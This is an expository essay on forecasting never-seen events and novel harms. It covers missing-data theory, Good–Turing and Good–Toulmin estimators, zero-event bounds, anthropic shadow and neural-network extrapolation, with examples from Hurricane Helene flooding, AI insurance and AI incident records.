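# Never-seen events: what learning systems can and cannot infer about them, and how novel harms are forecast

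## What it means for an event never to have been seen

A never-seen event is an event of a kind or strength that does not appear in the available data. Such events are a problem for every learning system, meaning anything that predicts from past cases, such as a neural network, a statistical model or a person. The recorded cases a system learns from are its training data. Prediction can be routine when the future resembles those cases, as when insurers use long crash records to price car insurance. But some of the harms that people most want to forecast have no record, because they are very rare or because the technology behind them is new. A novel harm is a harm of a kind that nobody has yet recorded for a given technology.

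An insurer deciding whether to cover companies that use AI has this difficulty. Thousands of unrelated businesses now use the same few AI models for hiring, lending and customer service. If one of those models has a serious fault, all the businesses using it could suffer losses at about the same time. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The study's nearest precedent for pricing this risk is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which was caused by conventional software rather than AI.

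Ordinary AI harms are beginning to have a record. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. More entries like these would help an insurer price the next copyright suit. They would help much less with a simultaneous failure, in which one cause produces a thousand claims, because small claims with separate causes reveal little about the chance of that happening. Insurance normally relies on losses being roughly independent, so that when one warehouse burns down, premiums from the others cover the loss.

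A *sample* is the set of recorded cases, out of all those that did or could occur. A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 1. People can't observe the distribution directly, so they infer it from the sample. The distribution's *tail* is its rare, extreme end, such as the few floods that rise far above a river's usual high water. A sample of modest size contains many cases from the middle of the distribution but few or none from the tail, so any estimate of the tail depends heavily on assumptions about its shape.

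An *out-of-distribution* case is unlike the cases that the training data came from, but it need not be extreme. If engineers dam a river, a model fitted to the river's earlier behaviour downstream will face out-of-distribution cases even on calm days. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues note in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* that a model's accuracy depends heavily on whether its training data represent the data it is used on.

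### Three kinds of never-seen event

Sometimes a familiar kind of event is missing from the sample. A family that has lived in one house for ten years without a fire has no fire in its own record, though everyone in the family knows what a house fire is. Suppose the chance of a fire is one in a thousand each year. About 99 in 100 such families will then have no fire in ten years, so they can infer almost nothing about their risk from their own record. They need a larger sample, such as the many house fires the fire service has attended.

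A familiar kind of event can also be stronger than any on record. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the southern Appalachians. Provisional U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) figures put the French Broad River at Asheville, North Carolina, at 24.67 feet, above the 1916 record of 23.10 feet, and the Pigeon River at Newport, Tennessee, at 29.72 feet, above the 1902 record of 21.40 feet. Newport had flooded before, but no earlier flood on record came within eight feet of this one. Anyone who had treated the 1902 flood as the worst possible would have been badly wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Nassim Taleb's term, the Lucretius problem, for the assumption that the past already contains the worst that can happen. More years of data help, but estimating the chance of a flood larger than any on record still requires extrapolating beyond the data.

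The third kind is the undescribed possibility, a never-seen event that nobody has yet put into words and so is on no list. Examples can come only from hindsight, because describing a current one would put it on a list. Carpenter and colleagues quote the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's advice that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the automobile. Someone listing the dangers of the first motor cars could have predicted collisions by thinking about carts. The traffic jam is harder to foresee because it is a property of a city full of cars rather than of any single car.

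Unlike the other two kinds, an event that nobody has described gives a forecaster nothing specific to assign a probability to. A forecaster can put a number, however poor, on a fire or a thirty-foot flood, but can include an undescribed event only under the catch-all hypothesis "something not on the list". Carpenter and colleagues build their model of catastrophic risk around a similar division, into events that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Events in the model move only from unimagined towards observed, because it explicitly assumes that nobody ever forgets what they have seen or imagined. Real institutions will often break this assumption. A flood that nobody alive remembers, and that nobody wrote down, becomes a never-seen event again for practical purposes.

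### How cases go missing from a record

A record can lack an event by chance or because the event itself interfered with the recording. The standard way to separate such reasons comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. It uses a table of values, *X*, that includes the entries nobody managed to record, and a second table, *R*, that marks each entry of *X* as recorded or missing. The classification is based on what the pattern of gaps depends on.

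If the gaps have nothing to do with any value in *X*, the data are *missing completely at random*. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The analyst loses some information, but the remaining data are not skewed. If the gaps depend only on recorded information, the data are *missing at random*. This name is a little misleading, because such data can have a very strong pattern. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the analyst can correct for this if the log records the surface. If the gaps depend on something unrecorded, possibly the missing value itself, the data are *missing not at random*. This happens when a worn scale fails mostly under heavy objects.

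Mitra, McGough and colleagues give the same definitions in symbols in *Learning from data with structured missingness*. They write the probability of a pattern of gaps *R*, given the table *X*, as p(*R* | *X*), leaving out here a parameter for the exact form of the relationship. This reduces to p(*R*) when data are missing completely at random, and to p(*R* | *X*<sub>obs</sub>) when they are missing at random, where *X*<sub>obs</sub> is the recorded part of the table. It does not reduce when data are missing not at random.

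The distinction determines when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Rubin (1976) showed in *Inference and Missing Data* that, for inferences based on sampling distributions, this is allowed if the missing data are missing at random and the observed data are, in a matching sense, observed at random. Otherwise the analysis has to include the process, which is often unknown. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders laboratory tests for only some patients. If the doctor chooses by age, the ages in the file explain the gaps. But if the doctor chooses by a suspicion of disease that is not in the file, an analyst cannot recover the reason for the gaps from it.

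During Hurricane Helene, a gauge measuring the height of the Nolichucky River at Embreeville, Tennessee, stopped reporting while the water was still rising steeply. On 30 September a field team confirmed that the gauge had been completely destroyed (USGS, 2024). Because the flood destroyed the gauge, the record lacks the flood's peak, whereas a flat battery in a dry June would have left out only a few unremarkable readings. A learning system trained only on readings from gauges like this one would represent rivers as milder than they are. More years of such readings would not correct the error, because each flood big enough to matter could destroy its gauge.

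Hydrologists can partly repair this sort of gap. After the storm, survey crews looked for high-water marks, and according to USGS, more than 40 gauges in North Carolina needed indirect measurements of the flow. The crews could do this because they knew a flood had happened and where. Gaps in the records of AI harm are harder to repair. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on two public databases, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both collect news reports, so a harm that no journalist covers has no entry, and nobody can tell from the database that it is missing. For most types of AI harm, figures on how many people use a given system are also unavailable, so even a complete list of harms would not give a rate.

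### Counting the possibilities

Many never-seen events are new combinations of familiar parts. The U.S. federal programme that backs terrorism insurance regularly has insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists seize a loaded cargo jet and blow it up over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider, whose service returns in four stages over a week. Hijackings, malware attacks and cloud outages have all happened before, but the whole sequence has not. Whether the attack counts as a known kind of event therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and the number of events without precedent grows very fast as descriptions become more detailed.

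Suppose a record describes each case by forty yes/no conditions, such as whether it was raining, whether it was dark, and whether someone had just updated the software. Every extra condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million, and forty give 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion. Even if a billion records all had different combinations, they would cover only about 0.09% of the total. With ten more conditions the share drops below one in a million, so no realistic amount of data collection can keep up.

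A learning system with a billion records does not necessarily lack information about 99.9% of what might happen to it.

### Weighing the possibilities

Many of the combinations may be impossible because conditions constrain each other. A road that is closed to traffic, for example, cannot have a traffic jam. If twenty of the forty conditions fully determined the other twenty, only about a million combinations could occur, and a billion records might well include every one.

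Other combinations are possible but have almost no probability. Suppose that each of the forty conditions is true in 1% of cases, and that they are all independent. The chance that none of them holds is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%, and the chance that three or fewer hold is 99.93%. Only 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 combinations have three or fewer conditions true, about one in a hundred million of the full set. A billion random cases, repeats included, would almost certainly contain them all. A record can therefore lack nearly all the possible combinations and still include the ones that make up nearly all cases.

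How reassuring this is depends on the assumptions. For a fleet of vehicles making a million trips a day, the remaining 0.07% would amount to about 700 cases daily, and the worst harms may well be among them. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In a hurricane, heavy rain, power cuts and closed roads arrive together, so combinations that are extremely rare under the formula become ordinary for a day or two. The insurer's problem with AI is similar, because a shared model can cause many failures at once, as a storm does.

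Software engineers have some evidence about which combinations are worth testing. The U.S. standards institute NIST studied reports of software failures from 1999 to 2004. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures depended on one or two factors, and all or nearly all on no more than six. A typical two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, whatever the other settings are. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. If no failure involves more than three switches, 33 well-chosen tests are enough; if the limit is four, 85 are enough. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 switches and therefore tries 5,984 different trios at once.

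Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) concede that nobody can know in advance how many factors must combine to trigger every fault in a system. The limit of six factors comes from failures that people noticed and reported, thousands of them according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. Those reports are good evidence about ordinary software, but weaker evidence about a failure that needs nine conditions and has not happened yet, because needing so many conditions at once would both make the failure hard to find and keep it out of the reports.

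You can describe an event clearly without knowing how likely it is. The Treasury gives insurers an attack scenario and asks them to estimate the loss, but its form doesn't specify how likely the attack is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely it was that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Some respondents were specialists in biosecurity or virology, and the rest were forecasters with strong track records. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

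Whether data can narrow such a range depends partly on the form of the question. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that prediction is impossible for a single yes/no event such as a nuclear war next year. Orlitsky contrasted this with problems that have many categories, such as predicting the next word in a text or which of 12,000 cities terrorists will attack. In those problems, a sample can support provable estimates even about categories that do not appear in it. One such estimate is of the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the categories absent from the sample. The probabilist David Aldous objected that these methods ignore structure in the data, such as differences between cities that affect their risk of attack.

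## Estimating the probability of what has not been observed

The best-known estimate of missing mass comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and I. J. Good were trying to read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. Part of the job, as Orlitsky described it at the National Academies workshop, was to guess roughly where in a large book an operator had found a password. Each word in the book had a tiny chance of being the password, so a list of past passwords could include only a few of the candidates. Good and Turing found that they could still use such a list to make a good estimate of the total probability of everything missing from it. The calculation uses only the size of the sample and the number of *singletons*, the kinds that occur in it exactly once.

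### Counting what appeared once

In a set of *n* records, each labelled with its kind, a record is a singleton if no other record has the same label. A singleton would have been new to someone who had seen only the other records, so the share of records that would have been new in this way is the number of singletons divided by *n*. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, each can be treated as a fresh draw made after the others, so this share estimates the chance that the next record will be of a new kind.

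The algebra is short. Let *p<sub>x</sub>* be the probability of kind *x*. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p<sub>x</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up the probabilities of all the kinds, each weighted by its chance of being absent, gives the expected missing mass *M*:

E[*M*] = Σ *p<sub>x</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>x</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that kind *x* turns up exactly once is *n* *p<sub>x</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>x</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, because its one appearance can be in any of *n* positions. The expected number of singletons *S*, divided by *n*, is therefore:

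E[*S*]/*n* = Σ *p<sub>x</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>x</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

These sums differ only by one in the exponent, so *S*/*n* is a good estimate of *M*. On average it is slightly too high. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give an upper limit of 2/(*n* + 1) on this bias. Random variation between samples matters more, and the error it causes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The formula doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

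Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports of harm from AI, and 60 of them are the only report of their kind. The estimated missing mass is 60/1,000, so the next report has about a 6% chance of being of a kind not yet in the database. That 6% includes kinds nobody has thought of, because the calculation doesn't use a list of possible kinds. But it also doesn't divide the 6% among particular harms or distinguish minor harms from disastrous ones.

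Orlitsky and his students tried the method on a database of more than 50,000 terrorist attacks in about 12,000 cities between 1992 and 2010. They used one year's attacks to predict the next year's in cities that had suffered few or none. Orlitsky reported that the predictions tracked the actual numbers well. This is encouraging evidence that the method can predict a familiar kind of event in new places, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have foreseen a new kind of attack.

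### Why the answer depends on the categories

An analyst has to sort the reports into kinds before counting singletons, and the estimate depends on how finely they are sorted. The 6% might come from broad labels such as "chatbot gives dangerous medical advice". If the analyst sorted the same 1,000 reports more finely, by medical condition, product and the user's age, many groups would split, and some of the new groups would contain a single report. If 400 reports then stood alone, the estimate would rise to 40%, although nothing about the reports or the world had changed.

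The 6% and 40% estimates can both be right, because the first is the chance that the next report needs a new broad label and the second is the chance that it has a new combination of label, condition, product and age. Splitting categories can never lower the estimate, because a report that was the only one in its category is still the only one after the split. The estimate for these reports is zero if they all fall into a single category called "AI harm", and 100% if the categories include the exact time and place of each incident, because every report is then unique.

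A missing-mass figure therefore means little without the list of categories used to calculate it. The best categories depend on what the figure is for. If a company wants to know how often its existing precautions will be irrelevant, it could put two reports in the same category whenever the same precaution would have prevented both. It should also choose the categories before counting, since an analyst who can change them afterwards can produce almost any answer.

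*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations with fewer than a chosen number of training records. One of the paper's datasets comes from motion sensors worn by two people, whose movements were divided into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data were the same.

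Blind-spot mass reached about 95% when the researchers sorted another motion dataset even more finely, with a minimum of five records per situation. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They take the match as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose how finely to sort both datasets, and a different choice would have given a different percentage.

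Their calculation also differs from Good and Turing's in using the observed frequencies as the probabilities, which gives every unseen situation a probability of zero. The hospital figure therefore means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code shared by fewer than five patients in the file. A model also does not necessarily fail in thinly covered situations. Pal and colleagues write a model's overall accuracy as the average of its accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered situations, weighted by how common each kind is. This is correct for any model, but it limits overall accuracy only if the model does badly where records are few, which depends on how well it generalises.

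Another approach replaces fixed categories with a measure of similarity. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the chance that a new observation will be close to a value that appears exactly *k* times in the sample, for *k* of at least one. The proof covers any definition of "close", even if the neighbourhoods overlap, but the guarantee is loose for small samples. With 1,000 draws and *k* = 1, it limits the mean squared error to about 0.024, which allows a typical error of about 15 percentage points. Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as close, as they would with categories.

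### What a clean record allows

Many safety tests have only two results, pass or fail. If every test is a pass, there are no singletons and the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but this does not prove safety. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a run of only passes surprising.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* serves as an upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this limit to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in an operation,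 provided they have more than 30 cases. For 30 cases, the approximation gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand uses. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures this way, multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. The true rate might be far below the limit. If it were one in a million, 3,000 tests would come out clean 99.7% of the time, and a billion uses would still produce about a thousand failures. Testers would need three billion clean tests to lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses. The same arithmetic applies to crash-free miles in a driverless car.

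The estimate depends on what counts as a failure, just as a Good–Turing estimate depends on how observations are sorted into categories. The stress-testing paper compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with broader ones that add answers where the model should have refused, and then incoherent answers. GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time in these tests. At that rate, counting them as failures would add about 61 million failures over a billion similar queries.

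People easily mistake the 3/*n* limit for an estimate of the failure rate. Drug regulators use the limit for side effects that never appeared in a trial but that doctors reported after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. In a trial of 300 patients, for example, a side effect that occurred in one patient would have an observed rate of 0.33%, while one that occurred in none would have a limit of 1%.

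*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes the problem worse. Suppose a machine has ten parts and each has passed *n* independent tests. Adding the ten separate limits of 3/*n* gives a limit of 30/*n* on the chance that some part fails. But if the ten failure rates added up to more than 3/*n*, the chance of no failure in any of the tests would have been below 5%. The combined record therefore supports a limit of 3/*n*, and the sum is ten times too pessimistic.

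A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the tests, and uses the results to update it. When no test fails, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, even if the prior is meant to add little information. After *n* tests without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). For 3,000 tests, that is about 333,000 failures in a billion uses. Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about half as many.

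Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend basing the prior on real background knowledge because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for a surgeon with decades of results from similar operations. A novel harm may have no such record, and the prior is then mostly someone's judgement. Testers can also learn more from the same number of tests by scoring how close each one came to failure. They can sometimes use extreme value theory to extrapolate from those scores to the probability of a failure.

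### How far ahead new kinds can be counted

Good–Turing concerns the next record. A forecaster may instead want to know how many new kinds will appear over the next year or decade. The standard example is about butterflies, and Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell it. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to fifteen times. Corbet then asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that adds and subtracts the columns of Corbet's table in turn:

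118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The alternating signs come from expanding a probability as a series. Suppose a species is caught λ times on average in two years, with each capture independent of the others. The chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>(1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup>), which expands to *e*<sup>−λ</sup>(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, the terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on. Adding each term over all species gives the expected number of species caught that many times. Corbet's table lists the observed numbers, which can be used in place of the expected ones without knowing any λ.

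If the new sample is *t* times as large as the old one, the formula multiplies the first column by *t*, the second by *t*², the third by *t*³ and so on. For a single further draw, *t* is 1/*n*, and the later terms are usually negligible. The result is then the number of singletons divided by *n*, which is the Good–Turing estimate. The formula is reliable up to *t* = 1, but beyond that the multipliers grow rapidly. For four more years of trapping (*t* = 2), Corbet's fifteen columns give an estimate of 8,388 new species, although the table contains only 435 species, and leaving out the last column changes the estimate to minus 188,220.

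Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted met this problem in 1976 when they asked how many words Shakespeare knew. The words he knew but never used in his surviving works correspond to the butterflies Corbet never caught. Efron and Thisted modified the formula to give less and less weight to the later columns, whose multipliers grow rapidly. Their version often worked well in practice for *t* above 1, but for forty years nobody could prove how accurate it was.

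Orlitsky and colleagues supplied the proof. They cut the series off at a random term and averaged over the possible cuts. The estimate tends to be too high for some cuts and too low for others, so averaging cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted's method is a special case. The researchers measured error as a share of *nt*, the number of new kinds if every new record were a new kind. If the random cut is chosen well, the mean squared error is at most a constant times *n*<sup>−1/*t*</sup>, whatever the distribution of kinds.

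This expression equals *e*<sup>−(ln *n*)/*t*</sup>, so it is small only while *t* is well below ln *n*, the natural logarithm of the sample size. The researchers also proved that no other method can do much better across all distributions. Reliable prediction therefore stops at roughly ln *n* times the original sample. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, and that of a billion is about 21, so a million times more data only triples this limit. These figures are rough because the theorem doesn't specify constant factors. A forecaster who knows the shape of the distribution from a source other than the sample can predict further.

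At the workshop, Orlitsky compared the task to reading the first tenth of *Hamlet* and estimating how many different words the rest contains. The play has about 30,000 words, so the sample has about 3,000, and the natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8. The rest of the play is nine times as long as the sample, which is already about as far as the theorem allows. By the same standard, a database of 1,000 incidents might support an estimate of how many new kinds will appear in the next few thousand incidents, but not in the next million.

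### Facts seen once and errors by language models

For a language model answering questions of fact, the missing mass consists of the questions that its training data never answered. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use singletons to set a lower limit on how often some models will state falsehoods. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a *base model*, one trained only to imitate a large body of text, to be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts.

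By the Good–Turing estimate, a high share of singletons, here birthdays that appear only once in the data, suggests that many other people's birthdays are missing. The model can't infer the missing dates from other facts in the data, such as a person's name or job. If it gives birthdays about as often as its training text does, it will sometimes have to guess, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

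The theorem applies under strict conditions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data contain no errors, though they may include "I don't know". There is only one way to write each answer, and the model meets questions from the same distribution as in training. With *N* training examples, the *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

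error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample. With 10,000 examples it is about 90 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% does not guarantee any minimum error rate. At the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum before subtracting δ is about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18.9% with a billion.

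The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For birthdays, δ covers the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is the difference between how common those answers are in the model's own output and in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text keeps this difference small, because a model with a large one could improve its training score with a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

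Later training can widen the gap, and the model can then escape the limit. A program that looks up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore does not prove that finished AI products must invent facts. It also covers only facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. A model can spell a word correctly in a sentence it has never seen, because it can learn spelling rules from other sentences. The singleton rate cannot show how much of a novel harm is patternless, like a birthday, and how much follows learnable rules, like spelling.

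### When the draws are not alike

All these results assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution, but the technology behind a novel harm often changes too fast for that to hold. Three thousand clean tests of last year's model can't be counted as tests of this year's model, and people may be using the new model for different work. Barrett, another speaker at the National Academies workshop, said that analysts would need to keep repeating the calculations because the systems they describe keep evolving. Repeating them helps if the systems change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect a sample, but not if a new product causes its worst harm in its first month.

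Orlitsky added that the methods can fail in competitive situations. A terrorist group that knows which cities the police consider safe may choose one of them for that reason, so the forecast changes the probabilities.

The draws must also be independent. If a tester gets 3,000 trials by running 30 prompts a hundred times each, and each prompt nearly always gives the same result, the sample is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper limit is nearer 10% than 0.1%. For the same reason, an insurer learns much less about the risk of a fault from a year without incidents if a thousand businesses all use one AI model than if each uses a separate system.

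Dependence between reports can distort a Good–Turing estimate just as badly. Suppose two newspapers cover every incident and a database stores both articles as separate reports. No kind of incident then appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, no matter how many kinds the database lacks. Removing the duplicates fixes this error if someone notices them.

Nuclear war is an extreme case, because it has no large set of comparable trials. Orlitsky excluded such one-off events from these methods. He mentioned a discussion of the probability of nuclear war in which Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Vinton Cerf, a designer of the early internet, could agree only that the risk was too high. Counting the 81 years since the end of the Second World War as 81 trials without a nuclear war would give an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. That would require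 treating the year of the Cuban missile crisis as a draw from the same distribution as a calm year in the 1990s.

### When the record depends on survival

A disaster can leave a gap in the record, as when a flood destroys its gauge, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to keep a record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could observe because they would have prevented the observers from existing.

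The simplest model Ćirković and colleagues use has one period of history and one possible catastrophe, such as a gigantic volcanic eruption. The eruption has probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the eruption happened, given that people exist afterwards, is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this is 1/11, or about 9%, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The ratio of the true probability to this one grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that nobody could survive.

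They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, where estimates rely largely on traces left on Earth. They propose studying the causes directly, for example by counting asteroids as well as craters. In the earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) looked to other planetary systems for evidence free of this bias. Dust around the nearby star Tau Ceti suggests that the star has about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Solar System.

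Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. If *P* is the probability of an eruption in each period and *Q* is the probability that an eruption is not fatal, the chance of seeing *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to *P*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *P*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>*Q*<sup>*k*</sup>. Because *Q*<sup>*k*</sup> does not depend on *P*, it does not affect which value of *P* the record best supports. That value is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, as it would be for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *n* flips.

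If the eruption rate really is 50% per period, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods, so the figure of 5.5 correctly measures how far their record understates that rate. This doesn't mean that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should infer a rate of 50%. At that rate the chance of lasting 100 periods would be about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>, while at a rate of 1/11 it would be about 1 in 5,000. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate, and this cancels the bias.

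The remaining dispute is whether people's own existence changes the calculation. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the same geological record as an Earthling but could never have died in an eruption on Earth. Because the two know the same facts about Earth, Thomas holds that they should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects disagreement about one premise, about how to assign probabilities when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. For the toy model, though, Thomas has the better argument, because a forecaster starts from the record and not from a known rate.

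Survival is evidence about risk only if the record wasn't assembled by choosing survivors. If a hydrologist picks a river gauge at random in 1926 and it is still working in 2026, its survival is evidence about the floods in between. If the hydrologist looks only at gauges that are working in 2026, their survival is no evidence about those floods, because the selection guaranteed it. A study of AI safety that includes only companies still in business would have the same fault. Even a complete record needs to be long before survival means much. Three years without a catastrophe, treated as three independent trials, are compatible with an annual risk as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

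## Why data alone do not settle what lies outside them

Missing mass is the total probability of everything a sample lacks. A forecaster usually wants something more specific, such as the height of a river after more rain than anyone has recorded. Predicting that height requires a rule relating rain to height that extends beyond the heaviest rain on record, and many rules can fit the same record.

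*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis on overconfidence in neural networks, uses a toy dataset of four points: (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (10, 100). The obvious rule is *y* = *x*². But this rule fits just as well:

*y* = *x*² + 0.01(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 10)

The added term is zero at all four recorded values of *x*, so no comparison with the data can separate the two rules.

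| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 1 | 4 | 9 | 64 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Second rule | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59.8 | 100 | 981.4 | 5,284.8 |

The rules stay fairly close within the range of the data, but at *x* = 30 the second gives almost six times as much as the first. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 produces a third rule, which also fits the four points and gives about −181 at *x* = 20. A fifth observation at *x* = 20 would eliminate at least two of the three rules. But multiplying the added term by (*x* − 20) then produces another rule that fits all five points, and the same method works for any finite number of points.

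### What decides between the rules

Most people would pick *x*² because it is simpler and bends less. That preference is an assumption about the world, often a good one, but it can fail badly. Suppose a levee has held back every flood in a town's records. The damage is zero every year, so the smoothest extrapolation is zero damage in future floods too. Someone who knows that the levee is six metres high can forecast the damage from a seven-metre flood better than someone who has only the damage record.

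We can also use a physical law to choose between the rules. If *x* is the time since someone dropped a stone and *y* is the distance it has fallen, in suitable units, the law of free fall gives *x*² and excludes the other rules. The law is credible beyond these four points because a great deal of other evidence supports it. But it ignores air resistance, so *x*² is too high for a long fall.

A symmetry narrows the choice of rule but does not always settle it. If *x* and −*x* must give the same *y*, the second rule fails, because it gives 1 at *x* = 1 and 3.64 at *x* = −1. But adding any multiple of (*x*² − 1)(*x*² − 4)(*x*² − 9)(*x*² − 100) to *x*² gives a rule that has the symmetry and fits the data. Engineers also build symmetries into neural networks. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so it can often recognise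 a cat in the corner after training on cats in the centre.

### How neural networks continue beyond their data

A network's design contains assumptions of this kind even if nobody chose them. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, far from the data, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction outward from the origin. The difference between the predictions' slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin.

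The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. But experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same behaviour, often starting close to the edge of the data. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions there.

In the toy example, the slope of *x*² at *x* = 10 is 20. A network that fitted the curve up to that point and then continued straight at that slope would predict 300 at *x* = 20, where the first rule gives 400, and 500 at *x* = 30, where the rule gives 900. In the experiments, the ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but did well on linear ones.

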